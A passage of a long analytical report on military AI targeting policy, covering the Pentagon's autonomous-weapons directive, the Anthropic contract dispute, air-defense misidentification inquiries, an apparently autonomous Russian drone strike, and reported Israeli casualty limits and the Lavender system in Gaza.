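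Hegseth also wants vendors' latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. If one of these models were part of a weapon's targeting software, every replacement would raise the question of whether the algorithm now differed substantially from the approved one, and 30 days would leave little time for the tests needed to answer it.

### The directive under revision

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the purpose is to account for rapidly changing AI and to ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Trump did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the wording on human judgment. The department does not appear to have published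 an update by mid-November, though it could have issued one without announcing it.

Supporters and critics therefore reacted to the order before they could read the updated guidance it called for. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group ARI, praised the plan to update guidance on autonomous weapons as capabilities improve. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

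The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasizes "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command. A revised directive could apply this to bypasses by naming the rank that may raise a limit and requiring a record of the decision. But the phrase would also allow any commander to raise the limit, as long as someone answers for the result.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April suggests where policy may be heading. According to NDTV, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also recognizes serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

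When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The 2023 directive does not require this, since it lets officials approve autonomous weapons. The statement therefore describes the department's practice, which officials could change without amending the directive.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, shows that officials apply softer guidance unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors questioned officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

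For an autonomous weapon under senior review, that last answer would indicate a serious gap, because reviewers must confirm that monitoring is in place before the weapon is fielded. The survey does not show that anyone broke this rule, since some projects were at an early stage and the sample also included surveillance and decision-making tools. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February, so program teams had few specialists to ask.

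### A supplier's limits and the Anthropic dispute

A company that supplies AI can also restrict how armed forces use it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted assurance in its contract that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. His January memo had already ordered the department to add "any lawful use" terms to its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

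On February 27, Hegseth ordered Anthropic labeled a supply chain risk, a designation that AP describes as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to Human Rights Watch, he then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the lawful-use terms. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

No officer can lift a contractual restriction of this kind. Even a colonel authorized to raise a drone's casualty limit to ten could not use Anthropic's technology in a drone that chose its own targets unless the company agreed to change the contract.

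The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to leaving that decision with a supplier. Soldiers could die if a company disabled a system they depended on in battle, and voters have no say over the company's executives. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But a promise of lawful use adds little protection if the law permits autonomous weapons and the department can waive or rewrite its own stricter rules.

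Human Rights Watch sees the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection is weaker evidence than Human Rights Watch suggests, because a military can refuse a supplier's limits and still enforce its own. But the Pentagon's own limits are looser than Anthropic's on fully autonomous weapons, which the directive permits if they pass the review.

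The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. An agency head may make an exception, but according to the White House, it can last no more than a year and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive puts neither condition on waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

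### Congress and the autonomous warfare command

The directive does not require anyone to report approvals or waivers to Congress, so any such duty has to come from a statute. The annual defense bill moving through Congress in 2026 would put more of the directive's safeguards into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but also wanted to write the existing senior review into law.

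That would limit the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only non-statutory requirements. The committee's bill would also strengthen the rule on human judgment by requiring the department to ensure that people exercise it, whereas the 2023 directive requires a design that allows them to.

Weapons would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. An authorized bypass could still be hard to find in these records. They would show which truck the drone chose and why, but perhaps not which officer had raised the limit from one to five. The strike also might not count as a failure under the new limit. Congress could fix this by requiring weapons to log each change to the limit, with the officer's name, the old and new values, and the expiry time.

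The committee gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the added legal duty of checking that weapons work as expected. But the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate draft was not yet law in November, and members of Congress were still working on a negotiated version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Much of the text on autonomous weapons follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. He could then take up the proposals again if they are dropped from this year's bill.

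The Senate committee also wants a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose responsibilities would include joint training, doctrine and operational employment. Hegseth spoke of an autonomous warfare command in April and, according to KJZZ, announced one in September. Neither description gives the command the power to sign a senior review or change a collateral-damage limit. But if the command writes doctrine, it could recommend who should hold those powers, and field commanders might adopt that recommendation in their orders.

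International rules may leave these choices to each government. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators got a requirement that humans verify AI-selected targets removed from a draft UN text, along with wording that weapons must operate "predictably" and "reliably". The Pentagon's own directive requires testers to assess a weapon's reliability before fielding, so the American negotiators opposed a reliability standard that their government already applies to its own weapons.

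## What incident investigations found when machine identifications were overridden or accepted

Most of the public evidence on how crews treat a machine's identification comes from air defense, where a missile or a fast jet leaves little time to check it. The software in these systems follows rules that people wrote, such as conditions on speed, altitude and heading, rather than rules learned from data. Investigators can therefore compare what the rules required with what the equipment displayed and what the crew did.

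### Rules and modes in air defense

Commanders set a weapons control status that determines how sure air-defense units must be of a target's identity before firing. Under "hold", units may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

| Status | Labeled hostile | Unknown | Labeled friendly |
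|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No |
| Tight | Yes | No | No |
| Free | Yes | Yes | No |

Self-defense is an exception in every row. The area's air defense commander normally sets the status and can delegate that power. In American practice, a subordinate commander may impose a stricter status on a unit but not a looser one. Similarly, in Arkin's prototype, one person can veto a shot, but it takes two to release a blocked one.

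Changing the weapons control status from tight to free exposes every unidentified aircraft in the area to fire without changing their labels. Under tight, an operator can expose one aircraft by changing its label from unknown to hostile.

The Navy's Aegis system uses rules called doctrine statements, which the crew enters and the captain controls. A simple statement might mark a contact as hostile if it approaches from a certain direction, flies above a set speed and sends no reply identifying it as friendly. The Army's Patriot missile system, like Aegis, can run with a human in the loop (Patriot's semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (its automatic mode). The crew selects the mode within orders from higher air-defense commanders.

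Many of these rules depend on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that the cruiser USS Gettysburg automatically challenges a target before any missile shot. The ship cannot fire if the target returns a valid Mode 5 reply, an encoded answer that only friendly forces can give. Eyer does not mention a way for an officer to bypass this block. The block protects only friendly aircraft, because an airliner has no Mode 5 code to send.

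### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes the report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and reviews by his superiors General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

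The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian planes. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the airliner was first detected. In that time, the equipment gave the crew one misleading clue and one correct piece of information that they failed to use.

Early in the flight, an operator received a single IFF reply in Mode II, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had set his device to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and that setting did not follow the selected aircraft as it moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a genuine reply from a military plane on the ground and attributed it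 to the airliner. Crist found this plausible, though nobody could confirm the source.

The ship's recordings correctly show the airliner climbing. But as it came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, even though his own display would have shown it climbing. Investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who is already convinced of an attack rejects data that do not fit.

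The captain's chief adviser on air threats repeated the report that the airliner was descending without checking the screen in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. A check would have been quick. The petty officer reported a drop of 1,000 feet per mile, and the airliner was covering five or six miles a minute, so if the report had been right, two altitude readings 20 seconds apart would have shown a drop of roughly 2,000 feet.

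Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, revised rules of engagement made clear that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers asked for permission to engage at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings. When it reached that distance, he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals that matched an attacking fighter. At nine miles, he decided he could not wait any longer.

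Rogers spent most of the interval focused on the boats. The large displays he was watching could not show altitude in real time, and he left the air picture to his adviser under a practice called command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander stops them. This resembles having a human on the loop, except that the commander supervises people rather than a machine. Rogers had also moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over that man's usual post. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check on reports from the operators below.

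The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because an aircraft nine miles away at more than 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that the contact would have kept its initial category, "unidentified assumed hostile", even without the F-14 label.

Crowe has a point about the category. Under it, the airliner had to prove it was harmless, and a plane that flew toward the ship without answering warnings could hardly do so. But Crowe also had a personal stake, because he had publicly described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry found both statements wrong. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because one indicator was missing,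 which suggests an accurate altitude report might still have influenced him.

Crist gave the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci did so. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for starting the fight with the boats and letting an airliner fly into it. He concluded that the Aegis system had worked as designed and that nobody had ever claimed it could recognize aircraft types. He still wanted the large displays to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci expected changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

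The Vincennes crew set correct data aside without noticing the conflict. Nobody overrode a software block, so a warning screen for deliberate overrides would not have appeared. Technicians also examined which of the ship's doctrine statements had been active during the engagement, the kind of record that could reveal a bypass.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq by accepting wrong identifications. In March 2003 an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew received no friendly IFF reply, believed a missile was coming at them, and had authority to fire in self-defense.

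A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also criticized the classification rule for covering anti-radiation missiles in general instead of only those that Iraq was likely to use. A returning jet could fit such a broad description, so the people who wrote the rule had a large influence on the outcome.

On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system also misidentified that aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later observed that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A crew with that training and one minute to act would need a second source of information, such as a working IFF exchange or another unit's radar, and enough time to use it.

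### Flight PS752, 2020

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's official investigation, the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, which introduced a 107-degree error. The airliner therefore appeared to come from a direction where the operator did not expect civilian traffic.

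The operator tried to report the target to a command center, but the message did not get through. His orders required permission to fire, but he fired without it.

The procedure formally required both a human in the loop and a superior's approval. But the rule was only an order, and the launcher could evidently fire without a signal from the command center. With the link broken, a lock requiring that signal would have prevented the launch. It would also have left the unit defenseless against a real cruise missile, which is probably the main reason an army would hesitate to build one.

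The shot breached orders and was not a command-level bypass. Because Iran was investigating its own forces, it had reason to focus on one unit's mistakes. A Canadian government team put more of the responsibility on senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners during a military alert.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, local time. The F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. Everyone survived. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile struck. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

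The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Air Force Times (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF equipment had also failed repeatedly. A new shift took over in the ship's combat information center while the jets were returning, and according to The Washington Times (2025), nobody on that shift knew about the IFF fault. The jets appeared as unknown contacts. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

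That belief was reasonable for someone who thought the IFF was working. An aircraft's failure to reply to a challenge suggests an enemy only if the system sending the challenge works. The operators needed to see the equipment's condition beside the label it produced. Similarly, an officer cannot interpret a drone's certainty score of 0.92 without knowing whether the camera was working properly.

Eyer's account, published before the Navy released its findings, adds details from unnamed sources. He writes that one operator did receive a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then switched off part of its radar so that its helicopter could land safely. When the radar found the jet again, someone marked it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer.

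TWZ's report of the official findings supports parts of this story. The ship had reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter until shortly before it fired, and a Navy officer said that software faults affecting IFF existed on other ships too. The claim that the friendly reply was lost comes from Eyer's unnamed sources. If he is right, the software should have kept the earlier identification, or at least displayed it, when a new contact appeared where the jet should have been. Burak Oktenli's rule is that permission to fire should lapse when a target track changes, and a useful counterpart would be to keep any reason not to fire in force after the change until someone has checked it.

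The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. His ship also directed air defense for the whole carrier group, whose admiral could overrule him. People outside the ship saw the mistake almost at once. Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the group's lawyer noticed friendly markers on what the ship had identified as an enemy missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

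According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, though both launches happened within about a minute, which left very little time to intervene. The rest of the five-minute delay mainly endangered a third jet, which the cruiser tracked but did not fire on. A human on the loop with full authority to veto an attack can still lose the chance to do so while working out what is happening.

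U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes. Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier did broadcast that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. The cruiser had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, TWZ reports, so the people on the radio had little practice working together.

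The Navy's investigators blamed the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also found that the crew had missed "multiple data points" showing the jets were friendly, The Washington Times reports. Both criticisms can be true because the crew trusted the IFF display and overlooked other information that contradicted it.

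The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges more strictly than Crowe had judged Rogers. Crowe asked what Rogers believed at the time and concluded that, given those beliefs, he had no other responsible choice. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Vincennes decision looks much worse by that standard, because a screen a few feet from Rogers showed the airliner climbing. Investigators could apply either standard to a commander who bypasses a casualty limit. They could ask whether the colonel honestly believed that the truck was a rocket launcher, or whether the evidence on the colonel's screens supported that belief.

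The Navy redacted the names and any punishments, so the public cannot tell who was held to account for the shots. A senior officer said only that accountability actions had been taken. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame in writing, saying he had failed to assess the combined risk of faulty equipment and an unpracticed group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ.

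### Why neither source can simply be trusted

In each case the equipment gave these crews both good and bad information, so they could not have decided what to do by following a rule to trust the machine.

| Case | What the equipment got right | What it got wrong or left out | A check that might have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The airliner was climbing | It picked up a military reply, probably from another aircraft | Comparing two altitude readings |
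| Patriot and the Tornado | Something was approaching | It classified a jet as a missile | A working IFF exchange or a second radar |
| Flight PS752 | An aircraft was in range | It showed the wrong direction | Realigning the radar after the move |
| Gettysburg | Several data points suggested friendly jets | It displayed the jets as unknown | A warning that the IFF was faulty |

In both incidents people disagreed, and those who were right had less influence, so a rule of trusting the person fails in a similar way. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody followed this up. Members of the carrier group recognized the F/A-18, while the Gettysburg's crew took it for a missile.

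A stray IFF reply had already suggested to the crew of the Vincennes that Flight 655 was a fighter when they set correct data aside and shot it down, killing 290 people. Patriot units killed three airmen in 2003 because their crews accepted a wrong classification. Training that responds to only one of these incidents could lead to the other kind of error, since officers taught to obey the display could repeat the Patriot mistake and crews taught to distrust the software could make more reports like the petty officer's on the Vincennes.

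A better rule would apply when two independent sources disagree about a target. The system could show the disagreement to the person deciding and hold fire while there is time to resolve it. On the Vincennes, it would have displayed the report of "descending" next to a rising altitude figure. This rule would cause delay, which sailors fear because of cases like the Stark. By the investigators' count, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. A pause that would have saved Flight 655 could lead to the loss of a ship if the contact is a missile, so a designer would have to vary its length with the target's distance and speed.

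Investigations cannot show which mistake is more common, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly accepts a label or correctly rejects one.

These cases are also about identification, and none of the inquiries describes an officer raising a collateral-damage limit. A limit would probably not have saved the 466 people on the two airliners, because a collateral-damage estimate would have missed them, as it missed the driver of the water carrier. The aviators in the other cases were not civilians, so an estimate would have left them out even if they had been identified correctly. The inquiries are therefore good evidence about the risk of relabeling a target but only indirect evidence about lifting a casualty limit.

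### The drone at the gas station

The Russian drone used in the July 6, 2026 strike at a Zaporizhzhia gas station may have had no crew to accept or reject the software's choice of target, probably the propane tanks. The drone instead hit the wall of a neighboring building, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's account of the New York Times investigation. A 19-year-old student and two men in their forties died.

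Much of the physical evidence seems to come from other drones. Rzeczpospolita reports that the American journalists saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The module that Ukrainian specialists examined was unencrypted, so they could read its code and see its stored images of terrain. They concluded from the code that developers had trained the system to recognize and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

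Other outlets say the computer came from the drone that killed the three civilians. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a Czech report on the same investigation, says that analysts found the module in wreckage from the July 6 attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also says the drone ran on an Nvidia computer. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) shows a module from a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian drone. Code from the drone itself would show what that drone could do, but code from similar drones supports the conclusion only if all of them carried the same software.

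According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thinks the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed. Ruberry's headline doesn't mention that the findings still need to be confirmed.

Ukrainian specialists found no antenna for remote control on the July 6 drone, but this does not prove autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita notes that a drone without such an antenna could be following a programmed route. If the drone really had no radio, nobody could have vetoed the attack or approved an exception during the flight, so any human override must have happened before launch.

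Readable code might also reveal the list of objects the drone was trained to attack, the certainty score it needed, areas it had to avoid, or a limit on civilian casualties. Of these, the published accounts mention only the objects. If investigators found a casualty limit of five, they could not tell from that number whether the limit had been lower the day before, such as one, or who had changed it. If they found no limit, either the developers never wrote one or someone removed it. A log on the drone might answer these questions, but an attacker has little reason to store one on a weapon that is meant to explode.

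The software may also have identified its target correctly. If it looked for a propane tank, found one and then missed, the recognition worked, and the failures were in the guidance and in the decision to put such tanks on the target list. An officer checking the identification would have found nothing to correct. To prevent the deaths, someone would have had to ask whether the gas station was a lawful target and how many people were there. Evidence of whether anyone did would be in the mission orders and planning files, which Russia holds.

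## What wartime reporting shows about raised limits

Gaza is the best-documented case of an army raising its collateral-damage limits while software supplied it with targets, because Israeli officers have described their orders to journalists. The public knows much less about Russia's orders in Zaporizhzhia. None of the systems in this section is known to have fired on its own, so the accounts show how officers behave once a limit is raised.

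### The order of October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israeli communities around the Gaza Strip that killed about 1,200 people. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership issued an order. It took effect immediately and let mid-ranking officers approve airstrikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, Kingsley reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News.

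The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement after the attack. It maintained that its methods had always been lawful and noted that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, The Forward reports. The two sides still disagree about whether the new rules were lawful. The army's admission is stronger evidence of the change than any anonymous interview, but it does not confirm the figure of 20.

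A year earlier, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Israeli site Local Call, had described looser constraints on expected civilian casualties, wider permission to bomb non-military targets, and an AI system that generated more targets than ever before. The investigation relied on seven current and former intelligence officials, according to Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza*.

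There is a case for raising a limit after such an attack. Israeli commanders feared another one, and if fighters live and work among families, a limit of zero rules out most strikes on them. This argument supports a higher limit for a fighter who is about to attack, but it is much weaker for a low-ranking man asleep at home.

### Limits by rank

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published with Local Call in April 2024, added figures for particular ranks. The article is named after software that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

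Only two of the six sources gave the best-known numbers. They said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative Lavender marked, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Previously, they said, the army had allowed no civilian deaths when killing low-ranking militants. They also said it had on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander.

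A separate investigation, +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, supports the figures for senior commanders. It drew on 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service, and sources said the army authorized "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths in attacks on these commanders. The army often did not know exactly where in the tunnels a commander was, so it bombed residential areas intensively. The officers also said Israel coordinated closely with American officials, in real time, on the expected casualty figures.

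| Target | Civilian harm reportedly allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Junior militant, before the war | No deaths | Two officers, in the AI Incident Database copy |
| Targets covered by the October 7 order | Up to 20 people endangered per strike | More than 100 interviews by Kingsley and others |
| Junior operative marked by Lavender, first weeks | Up to 15 or 20 deaths | The same two officers |
| Senior commander | More than 100 deaths | Officers in two investigations by +972 Magazine |

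Of the two limits of 20, one caps the number of people endangered by each strike and the other caps the civilian deaths allowed for each marked man. If two junior operatives slept in one house, the second rule would allow up to 40 civilian deaths, while the first would still allow only 20 people to be endangered. Two officers recalling "15 or 20" may also be remembering different weeks or units, or remembering the same order imperfectly.

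Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes under the limit of 20. The accounts are less clear about who accepted more than 100 deaths, though talks with American officials suggest that much more senior people were involved. The figures for junior operatives describe only the first weeks of the war.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Reporters have described three Israeli targeting tools. Lavender marks people, while Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, marks buildings and other sites. According to The Conversation, Habsora reportedly produces targets "almost automatically". The third, Where's Daddy?, tracks people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they come home, often to their families.

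The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Early in the war, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone, according to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024). One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just long enough to confirm the target was male.

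At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. But even an hour per name would have achieved little if the officer only checked the target's sex, because that check catches women marked by mistake but misses any civilian man whom Lavender has mistaken for a fighter. If the software were wrong about one name in a hundred, a rate invented for illustration, it would have wrongly marked 370 people.

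Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes two Lavender users who spoke to reporters. One said he handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The other said that everyone there had lost someone on October 7, and that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. He has a point about anger, since software does not seek revenge, but people had decided how many civilians could die for each target, and they did so during the same period of grief.

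Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the officers' story partly compatible with the Israeli military's own account, in which people identify and approve the targets. Software can gather scattered data about a person, like a specialized search engine, while people do the analysis. The accounts differ on whether an analyst really vetted the name before it went to the team that planned the strike. Both include a human in the loop, so the army's description of its procedure and an officer's description of how little he did under it can both be accurate.

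### A general order as a bypass

Suppose that in September 2023 an Israeli officer wanted to bomb the home of a low-ranking militant and expected 12 civilians to die. If the two officers are right about the earlier rule, he could not have done so. On the afternoon of October 7, an officer with the new authority could approve the same attack without exceeding a limit or requesting special approval from a superior.

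The order therefore worked as a command-level bypass for every later strike, even though a person still approved each one. It combined a human in the loop with a raised limit, which usually appear as alternatives. The officer could now check whether the estimate was below 20, which is easier than judging whether killing a particular man justifies 12 civilian deaths. The law requires that judgment for each strike, but a busy officer could easily treat an estimate below the limit as sufficient.

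The general approval of Lavender's lists did the same for identification. In principle, someone previously had to be persuaded that a man was a fighter, but after the approval his presence on the list was enough. The two permissions made each other more dangerous, because a wrong label would expose one innocent man under a limit of zero, but his neighbors as well under a limit of 20.

As in the example of the 20 vehicles, a limit per strike didn't show how many deaths were allowed in total. One officer said he had personally authorized the bombing of "hundreds" of homes of alleged junior operatives, and that many of the attacks killed civilians. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would have allowed up to 3,000 deaths over 200 strikes.

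The limit could protect people only if the army knew who was in the house. Kingsley describes the military's risk model as crude. In the Lavender article, officers said that software miscounted the people in each house and that some bombs fell when the target was not at home. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined another Israeli tool, which uses cell-tower data to track neighborhood evacuations. If planners used such data to estimate casualties, they could miss a family that was still at home but whose phone battery had died. If the estimate was 15 and the true figure was 25, the strike would pass a limit of 20, and the officer would believe he had obeyed it.

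The choice of bomb also increased the danger to civilians. An intelligence officer called C. told the journalists that the army did not want to waste expensive bombs, which were in short supply, on unimportant people. The cheaper ones could bring a whole building down on everyone inside. Under a limit of zero, a planner would have had to find a more precise weapon or give up the strike, but the higher limit for junior targets removed that pressure.

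### How far the testimony goes

The officers' accounts are good evidence of what they did, what their superiors told them they could approve and how rushed they felt, because separate teams of journalists heard similar things and the army has conceded that its rules changed. But the sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same officer spoke to more than one outlet. Officers troubled by what they did may also be more likely to talk than others.

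The officers' accounts do not establish whether a targeting program enforced the limits, for example by refusing to process a strike with an estimate of 21, or whether officers simply kept the number in mind. An engineer needs to know which, because the order may have changed a software constraint or only a human habit. Someone who used Lavender for a few weeks may also not have known which evidence it weighted most heavily. Human Rights Watch had some material besides testimony, including personal data on Gaza residents that the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake. Such documents can show what data a tool held, but only witnesses can describe how officers used the tool.

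Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* explains that The New York Times used the group's casualty data to show the effect of the new policy, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. One would expect that many deadly strikes after the limit rose to 20, but they don't prove that the higher limit caused them, because the army was also attacking more targets, using different bombs and fighting in crowded cities.

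The number of dead also cannot show whether a given strike stayed within its limit. In one case from the Times investigation, which The Forward retells, a strike on a senior Islamic Jihad commander killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The toll matches the limit in the October 7 order, but this may be a coincidence, since the limit for a senior man could have been higher and the planners may have expected fewer deaths. The army gave no warning. In 2014, a warning meant to protect civilians had helped the same man escape, so commanders had a military reason not to give one, but this removed a safeguard that a casualty limit would not replace.

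### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156 dead and an investigators' count of 157. In March, a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the early Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths. The later counts are somewhat lower than those claims but confirm the scale of the deaths.

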